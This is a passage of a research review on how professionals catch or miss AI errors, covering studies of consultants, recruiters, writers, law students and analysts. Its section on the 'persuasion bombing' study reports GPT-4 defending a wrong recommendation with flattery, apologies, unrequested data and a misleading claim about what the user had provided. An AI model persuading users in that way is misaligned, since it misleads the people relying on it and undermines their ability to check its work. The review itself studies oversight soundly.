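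About 60% were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with GPT-4 at every stage, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes disputing it. Another 27% were "self-automators", who gave it nearly the whole task, and 44% of them submitted its output unchanged. The remaining 14%, the "centaurs", kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for specific questions. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.

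Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. This fits the idea that doing the analysis oneself protects against a bad inference, but the consultants chose how to work, and better analysts may have seen less need for help. There were also only about 34 centaurs. A fair test would randomly assign people to do their own analysis before consulting AI.

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, report that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident defense of a wrong answer. Many users of automation fail to check its output at all. These cyborgs did check, but they treated a second answer from the same model as independent evidence.

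Another study, "GenAI as a Power Persuader", looked at these exchanges in detail. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes its sample as 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output on the clothing case. The researchers read the logs, found where consultants questioned or challenged GPT-4, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

When consultants challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically began by adding statistics and other information to support it. After further challenges, it would apologize, flatter the consultant and give assurances of effort, but keep the same conclusion. It would then use a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. In one reply, GPT-4 apologized for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating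 LLM Output?* adds that some replies contained large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm the user's own judgment.

Accounts of the sample size differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, which suggests that the 72 were those who tried to validate. The logs held 4,339 prompts, which would be about 18 per person for 244 people and about 60 per person for 72, a lot for a task that took half an hour on average.

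The study is good evidence that GPT-4 often defended its answers when consultants challenged them, but weaker evidence that the rhetoric changed anyone's mind. No comparison group received plain, neutral replies, so a consultant who gave in may have done so because of the flattery, because the extra statistics looked convincing, or because time was running out. The study also didn't compare the responses of more and less skilled consultants.

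It's also unclear how GPT-4 would have responded if its recommendation had been right. A useful assistant should defend a correct answer, and supporting it with figures is a reasonable way to do so. But a model may defend right and wrong answers in much the same way, in which case the strength of its defense can't help a user tell them apart. Because GPT-4 was mostly wrong on this case, measuring the size of this problem would require the same kind of conversations about a case it solved correctly.

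Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral answers instead of confident narratives. Checking elsewhere is sensible whether or not the persuasion theory is right, because the Kleding interview notes stay the same even if GPT-4 keeps recommending the wrong brand. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that critique another system's output, though these may have the bias toward their own work that Hong found in current models.

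### One case, chosen to defeat a 2023 model

The 19-point drop comes from a single business case, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They also picked the case because GPT-4 struggled with it. The result therefore estimates what can happen when a professional uses AI on a task it gets wrong, without any warning that it will, and not how much harm AI does in consulting as a whole. A real project would also include tasks that AI does well, and the gains on those might outweigh the losses.

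The experiment also can't measure discernment, because it had no matching case on which GPT-4 was right. A consultant who ignored GPT-4 entirely would have had about an 84.5% chance of success. The number of consultants who accepted a wrong output is uncertain too, since GPT-4's answer depended on the prompts and some consultants may have guided it to the right brand.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the case has a correct answer. He compares GPT-4's behavior to a business student defending their approach against a professor. Many business questions do have several defensible answers, and graders' agreement on which recommendations matched the official solution doesn't prove that solution was the only reasonable one. But 109 of the 129 consultants without AI chose the same brand from three options, using only the documents provided. If the case were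 open, they would probably have disagreed more. Even if another brand was defensible, access to GPT-4 still moved many consultants away from the conclusion that most of their colleagues reached without it.

Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023, which is a stronger point. The participants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April that year. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, documents how far published evaluations trail current models. It also cautions that a result from an older model isn't necessarily wrong, and that only a rerun can show whether it still holds.

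Current models would probably do much better on a case like this. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested recent models on open-ended business case questions, graded against instructors' solutions, and found that they perform well, although some disciplines remain harder. The grading has a gap that matters for error detection, because it checks whether an answer contains the points on a list, and an answer can contain them all and still include a false claim. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, though the researchers found no verbatim copies in the public collections they searched. Neither of these 2026 papers reran the Kleding case.

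If a new model solved the Kleding case, the 2023 result would no longer describe how consultants perform on it with AI. Their accuracy might exceed 84.5%. The finding about how people handle AI errors would still matter for tasks the new model gets wrong, and Epoch AI's tests show that there are many of these. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because consultants in 2026 have seen many more AI mistakes than the BCG consultants had, but also far more correct answers. The BCG consultants had known ChatGPT for only about six months, and some had probably never seen it make a serious mistake in their own field.

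## The recruiter experiment: does better AI make people check less?

The BCG researchers' phrase for their consultants, "falling asleep at the wheel", comes from an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a management researcher who also worked on the consulting study. All the consultants with AI used the same version of GPT-4, so their results can't show how a person's effort changes as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua studied this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper. The paper sets out a mathematical model in which better AI can lead to worse decisions, then tests it on 181 professional recruiters who received AI of different quality.

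The experiment's AI was a prediction algorithm that recommended whether to interview a candidate. It wrote no text and gave no arguments, so persuasive writing did not affect the results.

### When checking is worth the cost

In the model, a worker has to hire or reject a candidate who is either good or bad. The AI gives a signal, s, between 0 and 1, and a higher signal suggests a better candidate. The signal's precision is a. For good candidates, the probability density of the signal is

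f(s) = a × s^(a − 1)

and for bad candidates it is the same formula with 1 − s in place of s. If a is 1, every signal is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, and the AI is useless. As a grows, good candidates' signals bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

The worker uses Bayes' rule to turn the signal into a probability, P, that the candidate is good. If half of all candidates are good,

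P = s^(a − 1) / (s^(a − 1) + (1 − s)^(a − 1))

The worker can now follow the AI or check the candidate personally. A correct decision is worth 1. Checking always reveals the truth but subtracts C, which is less than 1/2, so it is worth 1 − C. Hiring without checking is worth P, and rejecting without checking is worth 1 − P. Checking is therefore the best choice only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

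Suppose C is 0.2. The worker then checks any candidate whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and otherwise follows the AI's suggestion. When a is 2, P equals s, so the worker hires without checking when the signal is 0.9 but checks when it is 0.7.

| Precision (a) | AI alone is right | Cases the worker delegates | Worker and AI together are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
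| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 74% | 96.3% |

Here, when the AI is useless, the worker checks every case and every decision is correct. As the AI improves, the worker delegates more cases to it. Each delegated case is less likely to be wrong, but at first the increase in delegation has the larger effect, so joint accuracy falls. It reaches a low of about 95.6% when the AI alone is right about 80% of the time, then rises toward 100% as the AI approaches perfection.

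The worker in this example is acting sensibly. Their payoff, after subtracting the effort of checking, rises with each improvement in the AI, from 0.80 with the useless one to 0.91 with the best one in the table. An employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't feel the tedium of checking is the one who loses.

Whether a better AI lowers joint accuracy, and by how much, depends on C, the cost of checking. Dell'Acqua's experiment used AIs that were right 75% and 85% of the time. When C is 0.2, the formula gives nearly the same joint accuracy for both, 96.0% with the weaker AI and 95.9% with the better one. When C is 0.1, joint accuracy is higher with the weaker AI (99.0% against 98.4%), and when C is 0.3, it is higher with the better AI (92.9% against 91.0%). So in theory a worse AI can lead to higher joint accuracy, but the theory doesn't predict that the weaker AI would do so in this experiment.

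The fall also depends on checking being nearly perfect. Suppose a check finds the truth only 90% of the time, the worker goes by whatever it finds, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1 from the worker's payoff. A check is then worth 0.8, as before, so the worker delegates the same cases. Joint accuracy starts at 90% with the useless AI and goes to 89.6%, 90.0% and 93.7% in the other three rows, so the fall shrinks to about half a point. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification and says that, without it, the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped.

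The same assumption leads to a second result in the paper, that distrust of AI always helps. A worker who underrates the AI checks more often, and every check reveals the truth. As Dell'Acqua points out, the assumption rules out an overconfident person overriding a more accurate AI.

The model has no term for expertise, but expertise fits most naturally into the cost of checking, C. With the 75% AI, a worker ends up wrong in C² of cases, which is 1% when C is 0.1 and 9% when C is 0.3. A novice may also be unable to find the truth with any amount of effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a later model of the same problem, treats checking as a matter of degree. Obvious errors take little effort to find, and each further step takes more, because it means redoing the calculation, looking for outside sources or asking a domain expert. In that model, only a worker's efficiency at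 doing the task matters before AI arrives. Once the worker delegates, the cost of verifying matters too, and a person can be good at doing the task but bad at verifying, or the reverse.

### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters through an online freelancing platform. They all had at least a year of recruiting experience and charged $40.25 an hour on average. Each received their usual rate for one hour (up to $100) and a bonus of up to $20 that depended on accuracy. A recruitment agency helped make the job look realistic.

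Dell'Acqua asked each recruiter to decide which of 44 applicants for a software engineering position to invite to an interview, considering only mathematical ability. The applications were built from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a math test, so each candidate had a true score. A decision was correct if the recruiter invited a candidate who scored above a threshold or rejected one who scored below it. Few studies of hiring can grade decisions this reliably, because companies rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

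The recruiters saw one candidate at a time and clicked buttons to open parts of the application, such as education. The software recorded the clicks and the time.

The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, and another had a "perfect" AI that was always right. The other two had real algorithms from an earlier project, in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict math scores from the same survey. The "good" AI was the best algorithm from that project and was right about 85% of the time. The "bad" AI combined two middling entries and was right about 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI learned from the instructions how accurate it was.

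Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, with feedback after each decision. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua analyzed 5,184 decisions.

### More time, but not clearly better decisions

The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

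| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how many clicks they made to open parts of the application was small and not statistically significant, so recruiters with the weaker AI seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

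Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made people more attentive, rather than the better AI making them less so. This effect partly wore off, with the extra time compared with no AI falling from about 12 seconds in the first 16 of the main applications to 8 seconds in the last 16.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the weaker AI made correct decisions more often by one percentage point, and a gap of at least that size would occur by chance about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful. Only the ten-point score showed a difference close to significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications).

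That score combines correctness with confidence, which recruiters rated from 1 to 5 for each decision. A correct decision earned 6 to 10 points, rising with confidence, and a wrong one earned 1 to 5, falling with confidence. People can therefore raise their score without making more correct decisions. They can be more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong, which would be a real improvement in judgment, or they can become more confident about everything. For someone who is right three quarters of the time, one extra step of confidence on every decision adds half a point on average. The gap between the two AIs was only 0.21 points, so less than half a step would account for it. The published tables don't report confidence separately, so it isn't clear which of these happened.

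Dell'Acqua also used the random assignment to the better or weaker AI to estimate how following the AI more often affects accuracy. More following was associated with lower accuracy on the ten-point score, though this was significant only at the loose 10% level, and there was no clear effect on correct decisions. The estimate is hard to interpret because the method assumes that the assignment affected accuracy only by changing how often people followed the AI, when it also changed how good the advice was.

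### Recruiters who overrode good advice

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024), who writes about behavioral economics, compares the recruiters with the AIs working alone. Collins reads the same table as showing that recruiters were about 72% accurate without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI would have scored 85% if nobody had changed its recommendations. By this reading, the recruiters relied on the better AI too little, and Collins advises taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

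The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many overrides helped and how many hurt. For every 100 applications, the better AI gave about 85 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and the recruiters overrode about 26 of the 100. Because each decision was yes or no, an override always turned a wrong recommendation into a correct decision or a right one into an error. The recruiters ended up with 74 or 75 correct decisions, so they must have overridden about 8 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones.

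The same calculation for the weaker AI gives about 47 overrides, split almost evenly between corrections and new errors. That would mean the recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time alone. Perhaps the weaker AI's mistakes were obvious to people. If so, the two AIs differed in the kind of errors they made as well as the number, which could explain part of the difference in the recruiters' behavior.

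Every override of the perfect AI was a mistake. Recruiters who used it read in their instructions that its recommendations had been right more than 99% of the time, and the practice round confirmed this. They still overrode about 15% of its recommendations, so they were about as accurate as the 85% AI would have been alone.

Dell'Acqua's model excludes this case because, in the model, workers who look for themselves always improve on the AI. The recruiters who looked for themselves relied on judgment that was less accurate than either algorithm, and more effort couldn't fix that. The group with the better AI made more errors through underreliance than overreliance, rejecting about 18 right answers and accepting about 7 wrong ones.

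Collins's recommendation is reasonable for the task as Dell'Acqua set it up, but it may not extend to ordinary hiring. The recruiters had to guess a single test score from a short form, which left them little room to use what they knew about people or jobs. Dell'Acqua argues that the conflict between AI quality and human effort matters most where workers have information that the machine lacks. Companies also have other reasons to keep a person involved. For example, the paper mentions that some applicants tailor their resumes to get past screening software.

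People sometimes reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tests whether people use AI less when they care how they look to others, even if they gain nothing by looking good. Participants in the treatment group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They rejected advice they knew was 85% accurate and used their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. Professionals whose reputations depend on good judgment might feel this pressure more strongly, though the experiment didn't compare them with anyone else.

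### What experience did

Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came from experienced recruiters, who did worse than less experienced ones with the better AIs. His explanation is that experienced people think more independently and override the AI more often, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is nearly always right.

| Self-rated recruiting experience | Correct without AI | Gain with 75% AI | Gain with 85% AI | Gain with perfect AI |
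|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 69.9% | +0.4 points | +2.5 points | +16.8 points |
| High | 73.2% | +3.1 points | +1.0 point | +10.9 points |

These are gains over people with similar experience who had no AI. Experienced recruiters gained less from the 85% AI, but they started higher. Adding each group's gain to its starting level still puts them slightly ahead, at about 74% against 72% for the others. They finished behind only with the perfect AI, at about 84% against 87%.

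The paper doesn't test whether the gains differed between the two experience groups. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could have produced all three differences. The largest, with the perfect AI, is about 6 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 7. The less experienced group had only 49 people across the four conditions, so even a sizable effect of experience would be hard to detect.

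The explanation about overriding is plausible but poorly supported, because the paper doesn't report how often each experience group followed the AI. The perfect AI was always right, so every wrong decision made with it was an override. Experienced recruiters must therefore have overridden about 16% of its recommendations, and the others about 13%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and uncertain. For the two imperfect AIs, each group's override rate can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

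It's also doubtful that the table compares experts with novices. Recruiters counted as highly experienced if they agreed or strongly agreed that they had "considerable experience" in recruiting, and 72% did. Everyone in the "lower" group had at least a year in the job. Recruiters answered the question after the task, so an hour of working with a good or bad AI could have affected how they rated themselves. Experience in recruiting also isn't the same as skill at guessing math scores from a form. Without AI, the experienced group was only about three points more accurate.

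The 30% of participants who said they had experience with AI in recruiting showed much the same pattern. They gained 4.6 points from the weaker AI and 7.9 from the perfect one, while the rest gained 1.9 and 14.3. If people overrode the AI because they knew recruiting, it would be surprising for familiarity with AI to have the same effect. Both questions may measure confidence more than skill.

If the recruiters' pattern is real, experience made them rely less on the AI even when its advice was good, which was not true of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

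### Would the result hold up?

Collins doubts the finding on accuracy because the treatment was weak and the p-value barely reached the usual threshold, a combination common among findings that later fail to replicate. Collins is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort.

Another problem is that the instructions described the two AIs in different words. They described the better one as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", with the "vast majority" of its recommendations correct. They described the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes", with the "large majority" correct. They also gave percentages, 85% for the better AI and 75% for the weaker one. Any of these differences could have made people more careful, though Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If the wording was responsible, a company could keep the better AI and describe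 it more cautiously. Collins proposes rerunning the experiment with different combinations of the descriptions.

Whatever the recruiters believed about their AI's quality probably came mostly from the instructions. They could also have learned about it from the eight practice applications, but few people would notice the difference in so small a sample. An AI that is right 75% of the time gets six of eight right on average, and one that is right 85% of the time gets just under seven.

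The paper seems to have changed little since 2022. In June 2026, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) still listed it as a 2022 working paper. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

The experiment has become well known, and popular accounts make its results sound firmer than they are. In the book *Co-Intelligence*, which Big Think excerpted, Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless and didn't improve over time, while those with low-quality AI improved their skills. Collins quotes another line from the book, which says that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The paper's tables don't support these claims about skill and accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI were slightly more accurate than those without it, though not significantly. The weaker AI's benefit didn't grow over the main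 part of the task, as it was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and doesn't mention that the advantage in correct decisions wasn't statistically significant.

### A larger test of effort

The closest later evidence comes from a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 members of the public to judge whether each of 30 statements, such as claims drawn from Wikipedia tables, was true. Beside each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. The researchers compared cases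 where the same AI was more or less certain, whereas Dell'Acqua gave different people better or worse AI.

People did check less when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated certainly true than on one rated 50-50. Accuracy still rose as the ratings became more certain in either direction, and the researchers conclude that the loss of effort was too small to cancel the benefit of better information. They explicitly contrast this result with the recruiter experiment.

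They also found the underreliance that Collins saw in the recruiters' results. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by following it every time. When the AI was at 50-50, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment clearly helped. Overall they were right on 73.5% of statements, almost exactly what the AI would have scored alone.

Agarwal and colleagues traced most of the resistance to overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate and too much weight to their own information. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The best arrangement the researchers found let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. This raised predicted accuracy to 75.1%, and accuracy in a second round of the experiment came close to that.

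None of these participants were recruited as experts, so the study doesn't show whether specialists would make better decisions about when to override the AI. Its design also depends on an AI whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, people would still receive some of the cases but would add almost nothing to accuracy.

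A company could instead pay people to keep checking, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose it pays reviewers $50 for each error they catch. If one output in ten is wrong, a thorough reviewer earns $5 per output on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer earns 50 cents, and the company would have to pay $500 per error to restore the original reward. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarizes an analysis of this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. They find that a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI, or accept occasional failures, because constant vigilance costs too much. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

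## Writers, lawyers and analysts working with AI inside and outside their own field

The recruiters could only accept or override a yes-or-no recommendation. People who write or code with a chatbot can also edit its output, and their edits may improve it or make it worse. Several experiments compare the finished work of people whose fields are more or less closely related to the task. These comparisons show who produces good work with AI, but they are less informative about who catches its errors, because a good article may come from a person who caught the AI's mistakes or from an AI that made none.

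### Articles for a trading company's website

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested 78 employees of IG Group, a UK trading company. Twelve were web analysts, who regularly write investing articles for IG's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who do related work but don't normally write these articles, and 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Everyone planned an article (its outline, keywords and main points) and then wrote it. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, IG's own generative AI tool.

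*Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) give the average grades on a five-point scale.

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Plan, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

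AI closed the gap in planning. In writing, it raised the marketing specialists' scores to the web analysts' level, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 with or without it. Across all participants, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without.

The groups were small. If the researchers split the web analysts evenly, only six of them wrote with AI. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between those six and the 13 marketing specialists would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. So the marketing specialists could have been as far behind the web analysts as the technology specialists were without the experiment detecting it.

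Interviews help explain the technology specialists' low grades. In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (2026), Candelon and Bojinov report that the specialists cut "marketing spin" from the AI's text, made articles too short to rank well in search engines, and deleted calls to action, such as lines inviting the reader to open an account. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

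These people removed text that suited its purpose, which is underreliance rather than a failure to notice AI errors. But Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists simply pasted the AI's suggestions into their articles. Bojinov similarly told Charter, a publication about work, that people outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model" and might catch only blatant errors.

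Grading the AI's unedited drafts would help to show which explanation matters more. If those drafts scored 3.9, the web analysts barely improved them and the technology specialists made them worse. If they scored 3.4, the web analysts improved them by half a point and the technology specialists added nothing. The final grades would be the same in both cases. The drafts may also have differed from the start, since someone who knows marketing can ask the AI for more useful things.

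Factual errors might not have affected the grades much. Rand says the researchers judged clarity and writing competence with a scoring chart from IG's head of research, but Harvard Business Review says IG executives did the rating. If the chart covered only clarity and competence, a well-written article could have scored highly despite a false statement about how an option works. A developer at a trading company might be more likely than a marketer to notice the error, so the study's "experts" were experts in writing for the website, not necessarily in investing.

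### Consultants doing data science

Earlier experiments, including one by Noy and Zhang in 2023, tested AI on work within people's existing skills. In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data-science tasks outside their existing skills (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the consultants ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session on prompting. The others learned to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person received two of three 90-minute tasks, and 487 completed both. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

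In the coding task, consultants had to write Python code to clean and combine two sets of customer data. In the statistics task, they had to find mistakes in AI-generated analysis, interpret graphs and calculate probabilities. In the prediction task, they received historical football results and had to judge how predictable each match was. The researchers designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would give a wrong answer on its own.

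The table shows how far each group's average score fell below the data scientists' average, in percentage points.

| Task | All, no AI | All, with ChatGPT | Competent coders, no AI | Competent coders, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 56 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 47 | 20 |

The paper says that consultants with ChatGPT matched the data scientists on coding but not on statistics, although they trailed by 14 points on coding and 12 on statistics. The coding estimate was less precise, so the true gap could have been zero. The coding scores also gave credit for each correct step, but the final answer was right only if all ten steps were. Of the 167 people who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT, five got everything right, and nobody without ChatGPT did. A manager who needed a correct list of customers would have had to send back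 nearly all of this work.

Consultants using ChatGPT remained furthest behind the data scientists on the prediction task, where they had to choose a method as well as carry it out. The task had no single right answer, so the researchers measured how close each person came to the nearest data scientist's answer. This could penalize a sensible approach that none of the 44 data scientists had thought of. But a novice may be unable to recognize that a method is unsuitable, because the code still runs and produces believable numbers.

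Wiles and colleagues report that the least experienced coders gained the most on coding and statistics. The averages support this for statistics, where ChatGPT raised scores by 20 points overall and by 16 among competent coders. But competent coders gained more than the overall average on both coding (51 points versus 49) and prediction (27 versus 17). Skill may therefore increase the benefit of AI when people have to decide what to do with its advice. This is tentative because participants rated their own coding ability and the differences in gains may be due to chance.

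The statistics task came closest to testing error detection. In one part, participants saw a flawed plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, presented as AI output. Consultants with ChatGPT did better on the task as a whole, so AI may help people check AI-generated work. The researchers supplied the flawed plan, so ChatGPT was not justifying its own earlier answer, as it was in the 758-consultant experiment. But the task score also covered graphs and probability, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the written answers. A data scientist validated the grading, though an AI grader might still favor answers written with a similar model.

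Using ChatGPT also made people worse at predicting when it would fail. After the tasks, participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven new problems. GPT-4 could not solve four of them, including choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe. People who had just used ChatGPT rated its chance of success on those four 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did. That could lead them to check its work less, but consultants who had been overconfident about GPT-4 at the start still gained almost as much from it as the others.

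### Law students and invented material

A lawyer can produce a clear, well-organized memo that cites a nonexistent case. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for such citations, so the number of invented claims in finished work matters as much as the work's average grade.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained the most.

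Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer tools. The first, o1-preview, is an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The second, Vincent AI, is a legal research product that bases its answers on real sources it retrieves. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, says 127 students each completed six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI. The assignments included a client email, a legal memo and a contract.

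Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The grades combined accuracy and analysis with clarity, organization and professionalism, so they could rise even if the legal content was no more accurate. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The exception was that o1-preview improved accuracy when students analyzed a single document supplied with the assignment, which gave them everything they needed to check the AI's claims.

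The researchers also counted hallucinations in the finished assignments, which could be made-up facts or made-up cases. They found 11 in work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. Each condition covered about 250 assignments, so the rate was roughly four per 100 assignments with o1-preview and one or two per 100 in the other conditions.

vLex, the company that made Vincent, emphasized in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent produced fewer hallucinations than people working without AI. The counts were 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI, a difference too small to be evidence of that. Even the difference between o1-preview and no AI, 11 to 4, is uncertain. If hallucinations occurred independently, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if several hallucinations came from one student's memo.

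These counts also don't measure how well the students checked. Suppose o1-preview produced 22 hallucinations and the students using it removed half, while Vincent produced three and the students using it removed none. The finished work would contain 11 and three, as in the experiment, even though only the o1-preview group had caught any errors. Calculating a hit rate requires the number of errors in the AI's output before anyone edited it. The experiment also had no practicing lawyers for comparison.

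*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a later trial that Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published in April 2026, looked at whether students who use AI early in a legal task understand the law less well afterward. The trial had about 100 second- and third-year students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away. A student who understands the relevant law has a better chance of noticing a wrong answer, but better legal reasoning doesn't directly show how well students catch AI errors.

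### Financial analysts in their own field

People who know their field can also produce less accurate work with AI. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts around the 2023 launch of an AI platform by FactSet, a financial data company. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics in their reports, but their forecast errors rose by 59%.

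The larger errors could have occurred even if the AI was accurate. Xue and colleagues attribute them to analysts' difficulty in combining a more balanced mix of information, especially when they had a lot to process. An analyst could verify every fact in a report and still give too much weight to a minor risk that the AI had turned up. Placebo tests linked the change to FactSet's AI, but the study wasn't randomized, so analysts who adopted the AI may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their forecasts.

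### How novices can gain most and still miss most errors

The law students and consultants provide some evidence that AI helps less skilled people most. This is compatible with novices missing more AI errors, because a gain is measured from what a person could do without AI. Suppose a is the share of tasks the AI gets right, r is the share of its errors that a person finds and repairs, and s is the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The share of finished work that is right is then

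a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

In a hypothetical example, an expert working alone gets 80 of 100 tasks right, a novice gets 40, and the AI gets 85. The expert corrects 60% of the AI's errors and the novice corrects 20%, and neither changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 80 | 40 |
| Right with AI | 94 | 88 |
| Gain from AI | 14 | 48 |
| AI errors left in, out of 15 | 6 | 12 |

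The novice gains more than three times as much as the expert but leaves twice as many errors. If the AI improves to 95 right answers, the expert finishes with 98 and the novice with 96, so their work looks almost the same even though the expert is still three times as likely to repair an error. But if the novice also spoils a tenth of the correct answers, the novice's score falls from 96 to about 86. With a good enough AI, leaving correct work alone can matter more than catching errors, which may explain the results of the technology specialists at IG.

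Skills other than knowing the subject may also help determine r and s. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from AI. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from it and at filtering and verifying those answers, while people who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. The comparison is partly circular, since the measure of skill with AI includes checking its answers. Participants were also learning an unfamiliar subject, so too few of them may have had real expertise for prior knowledge to show an effect.

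The gap between the expert and the novice in the table also depends on the type of task. On tasks where the AI is right only 40% of the time, the expert will get 76 of 100 right and the novice 52, if they repair the same shares of its errors as before. A company that has only seen them finish within six points of each other might reasonably assign them the same work.

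## Errors planted in front of professionals

To measure how many AI errors professionals catch, researchers have to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. They can then show everyone the same mistake and see who accepts it. To measure discernment, they also need to include correct advice, but not all of them do.

### Teachers and a mark that was always wrong

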